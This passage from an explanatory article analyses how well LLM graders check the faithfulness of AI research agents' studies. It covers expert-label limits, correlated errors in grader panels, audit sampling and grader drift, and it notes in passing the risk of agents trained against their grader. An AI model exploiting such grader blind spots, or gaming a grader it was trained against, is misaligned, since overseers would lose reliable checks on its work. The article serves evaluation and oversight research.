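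All of these methods need expert labels, which statistics computed from the grader's own verdicts can't replace. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists with known correct marks. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for Haiku's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it did not reveal that Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of items. Nearly all of Haiku's errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. An equally lenient faithfulness checker would pass about one in ten missing steps.

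### The limit when the grader is no better than the agent

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction for the grader's errors can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however much work the grader grades.

For research agents, let $b$ be the share of studies that are faithful and $A$ the share on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict. The theorem states that

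$$0.5 \le A \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le 0.5.$$

In other words, the grader gets at least half of its verdicts right but errs at least as often as the agent does. The limit on labels also assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that experts check a random sample, and that the estimation method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no method of this kind beats the weighted correction described above, so the saving depends only on $\rho^2$. A search over every combination of error rates that the condition allows then shows that $\rho^2$ never exceeds one half.

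To see where the limit comes from, suppose 100 of 1,000 studies are unfaithful and the grader is wrong about 100 studies. At best, it catches all 100 unfaithful studies and wrongly flags 100 faithful ones. Its approvals are then always right, but half its flags are wrong. The variance left among the 200 flagged studies is $200 \times 0.25 = 50$, compared with $1000 \times 0.09 = 90$ for the whole collection without a grader. Experts therefore need $50/90$, or 56%, of the labels they would need without a grader. If failures and grading errors both become rarer at the same rate, this share approaches 50% but never drops below it.

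The same number of errors can also be worth much less:

| Grader, right on 900 of 1,000 studies | Unfaithful studies caught | Faithful studies flagged | $\rho^2$ | Labels still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errs only by flagging too much | 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Errs equally in both directions | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All three graders agree with experts 90% of the time, so a published agreement rate doesn't reveal how many labels a grader will save.

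In experiments, Dorner and colleagues usually found savings well below the limit. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, pass/fail grading saved more than half the labels only when the best models of 2024 graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, GPT-4 came close to saving half the labels but never did. The theorem still applies even though these models are long out of date, because it depends on how good the grader is relative to the agent.

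The limit does not apply to a grader that is clearly more accurate than the agent. If the grader makes $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the agent, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, each expert label can count for up to $2/\varepsilon$ labels. A grader with a quarter of the agent's error rate could in principle make each label count for eight.

A grader could plausibly be more accurate than the agent when judging faithfulness, because checking can be much easier than doing the work, especially for a grader that can run code, as Replica's can. However, the grader must be more accurate as agents improve. A grader that is right about 85% of studies is more accurate than an agent whose studies are faithful 60% of the time, but less accurate than one whose studies are faithful 90% of the time.

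The theorem also concerns only average scores, so it doesn't limit how useful a grader is for finding unfaithful studies. With the grader in the table's first row, experts could find every unfaithful study by reading the 200 flagged ones, a fifth of the collection. But to rely on this, they would have to know that the other 800 were all faithful, and even showing that fewer than 1% of them are unfaithful takes up to 300 checks that find no unfaithful studies.

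### Several graders are not several votes

Using more graders seems an obvious way to get a more accurate one, but models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ graders each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr).$$

The panel therefore carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

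independent graders. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$, so at $r = 0.4$ even a thousand graders are worth only 2.5.

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten set-ups of five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the nine-model panel on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel did about as well as its best member on this dataset, and worse than its best member on two similar ones.

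The other two panels come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The three frontier models were each 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two answers, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Adding small open models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, up from 1.9. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

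Even graders that work quite differently can fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On the rubric items where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these may be doubtful labels rather than real errors, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items that more than one person rated. The result is still a reason for caution about letting a cheap grader decide when it is confident and passing the rest to a better one, which is a popular way to save money. The confident errors never reach the better grader, which would have repeated most of them anyway.

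None of these panels checked research code, where the correlations could be higher or lower. A project can measure its own correlations by having all its graders score the studies that experts have already labelled.

The formula also applies to expert labels from the same study. Suppose experts grade 50 leaf criteria in each of 20 submissions, and the grader's errors within a submission have a correlation of 0.2. The 50 labels from each submission are then equivalent to $50/(1+49\times0.2)$, or about 4.6, independent labels, and all 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 93. Grading fewer criteria in each of more submissions would test the grader better for the same effort.

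### Which studies the experts should read

Most projects can't have experts check everything, so they have to choose which studies experts read. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 studies are unfaithful. The grader catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 90 faithful ones, so it flags 170 in all. The experts have 2,040 hours, enough for 170 checks. The figures for the random and top-ranked choices are averages, and the top-ranked figure assumes that the grader ranks the studies it approves no better than chance.

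| What the experts read | Unfaithful studies they find | What they don't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random 170 | 17 | 83 unfaithful studies, though they can estimate the number |
| The 170 that the grader flagged | 80 | 20 unfaithful studies that the grader approved, with no way to estimate the number |
| The 170 that the grader ranked highest | 4 | 96 unfaithful studies, and every sound study that the grader ranked too low |

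Experts who read only the flagged studies find the most errors, but they learn only about the grader's precision. If the grader had caught 8 unfaithful studies instead of 80, they would see a short list of flags and might conclude that the agent was doing well.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty items in a collection of sentence pairs. A panel of models agreed with the human majority on about 95% of pairs, but found only 11% of the faulty ones. A single person found 47%, despite agreeing with the majority less often. Anyone who reviewed only the pairs the panel flagged would have missed about nine-tenths of the faulty ones.

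Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors, sought human expert reviews only for the papers that AI models scored highest. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers invited human experts to review the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, without showing them the models' reviews, and accepted 48.

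This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers for a conference that needed to pick a few dozen papers. It protected the programme from bad papers that the models rated highly. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only the favourable results. But no human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

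The selection also makes the models' accuracy hard to judge. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Papers qualified partly because the models had scored them highly, so these differences may not hold for the other papers. If experts had also read a random sample of 29 rejected papers and found none worth accepting, the organisers could have been 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the rejections were mistakes.

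A project can combine the advantages of flags and random audits by checking both groups at different, known rates. In the example with 1,000 studies, experts could check a random half of the 170 flagged studies and a random tenth of the 830 approved ones, for a total of 168 checks. On average they would find 40 unfaithful studies among the flagged ones and 2 among the approved ones. Each flagged study in the sample stands for two and each approved one for ten, so the estimated total is $40 \times 2 + 2 \times 10 = 100$. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a simple random sample of the same size, and the experts find 42 unfaithful studies instead of 17.

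The approved group is the weak point, because a few dozen checks can't rule out that the grader missed many unfaithful studies. Even if experts found none in all 83 checks, up to 3.5% of the approved studies, or nearly 30, could be unfaithful.

### When a validation expires

Expert labels show how one grader performed on one agent's work. They become less informative when the agent, the grader or the task changes.

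A new agent makes different mistakes, which can be harder for the same grader to detect. An old agent might leave out the running average, which is easy to detect, while a newer one might store the average correctly but update it at the wrong point in the training loop. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes the resulting grading error as dependent on the agent's version. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 90% agreement can overstate one agent's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so it could rank an agent above one that is almost 20 points better. They conclude that each model needs a new estimate of the grader's bias. The risk is probably greatest if developers have trained the new agent against the grader.

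Changing the grader takes less expert work, because the new grader can be tested on studies that experts have already labelled. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends doing this before the new grader scores anything that matters. If its scores all differ from the old grader's by a similar amount, the project can adjust for the difference. If some studies rank differently, the project has to regrade the old work. If the new grader can't tell good work from bad, the project shouldn't use it.

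Graders can also change without notice when a provider updates a model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of labelled items into the grader's normal work. Because the items and labels stay the same, the grader must have changed if its scores on them shift by more than chance would explain. The set can't reveal a new kind of error by the agent, because it contains only old work. It also stops being useful if the labels end up in a later grader's training data.

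The task can change even if both models stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed grader that agrees less with people because the cases have changed. It warns that rewriting the grader's prompt to fix new failures can cause errors on cases it used to get right. The organisers of Agents4Science tuned their AI reviewers on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2025, then used them on agent-written papers, about a third of which came from other fields. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that the same simple grading method worked best on tests of essays, biology and safety, but still urges developers to validate graders against experts in the relevant field before using them.

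New agents will probably take up the most expert time. At 197 checks for each release and six releases a year, experts would spend 14,184 hours a year, or about seven people working full time. A smaller test could show when a full one is necessary. Sixty random checks, which would take 720 hours, would almost certainly detect a fall in the grader's agreement with experts from 90% to 70%, but would detect a fall to 85% less than a third of the time.
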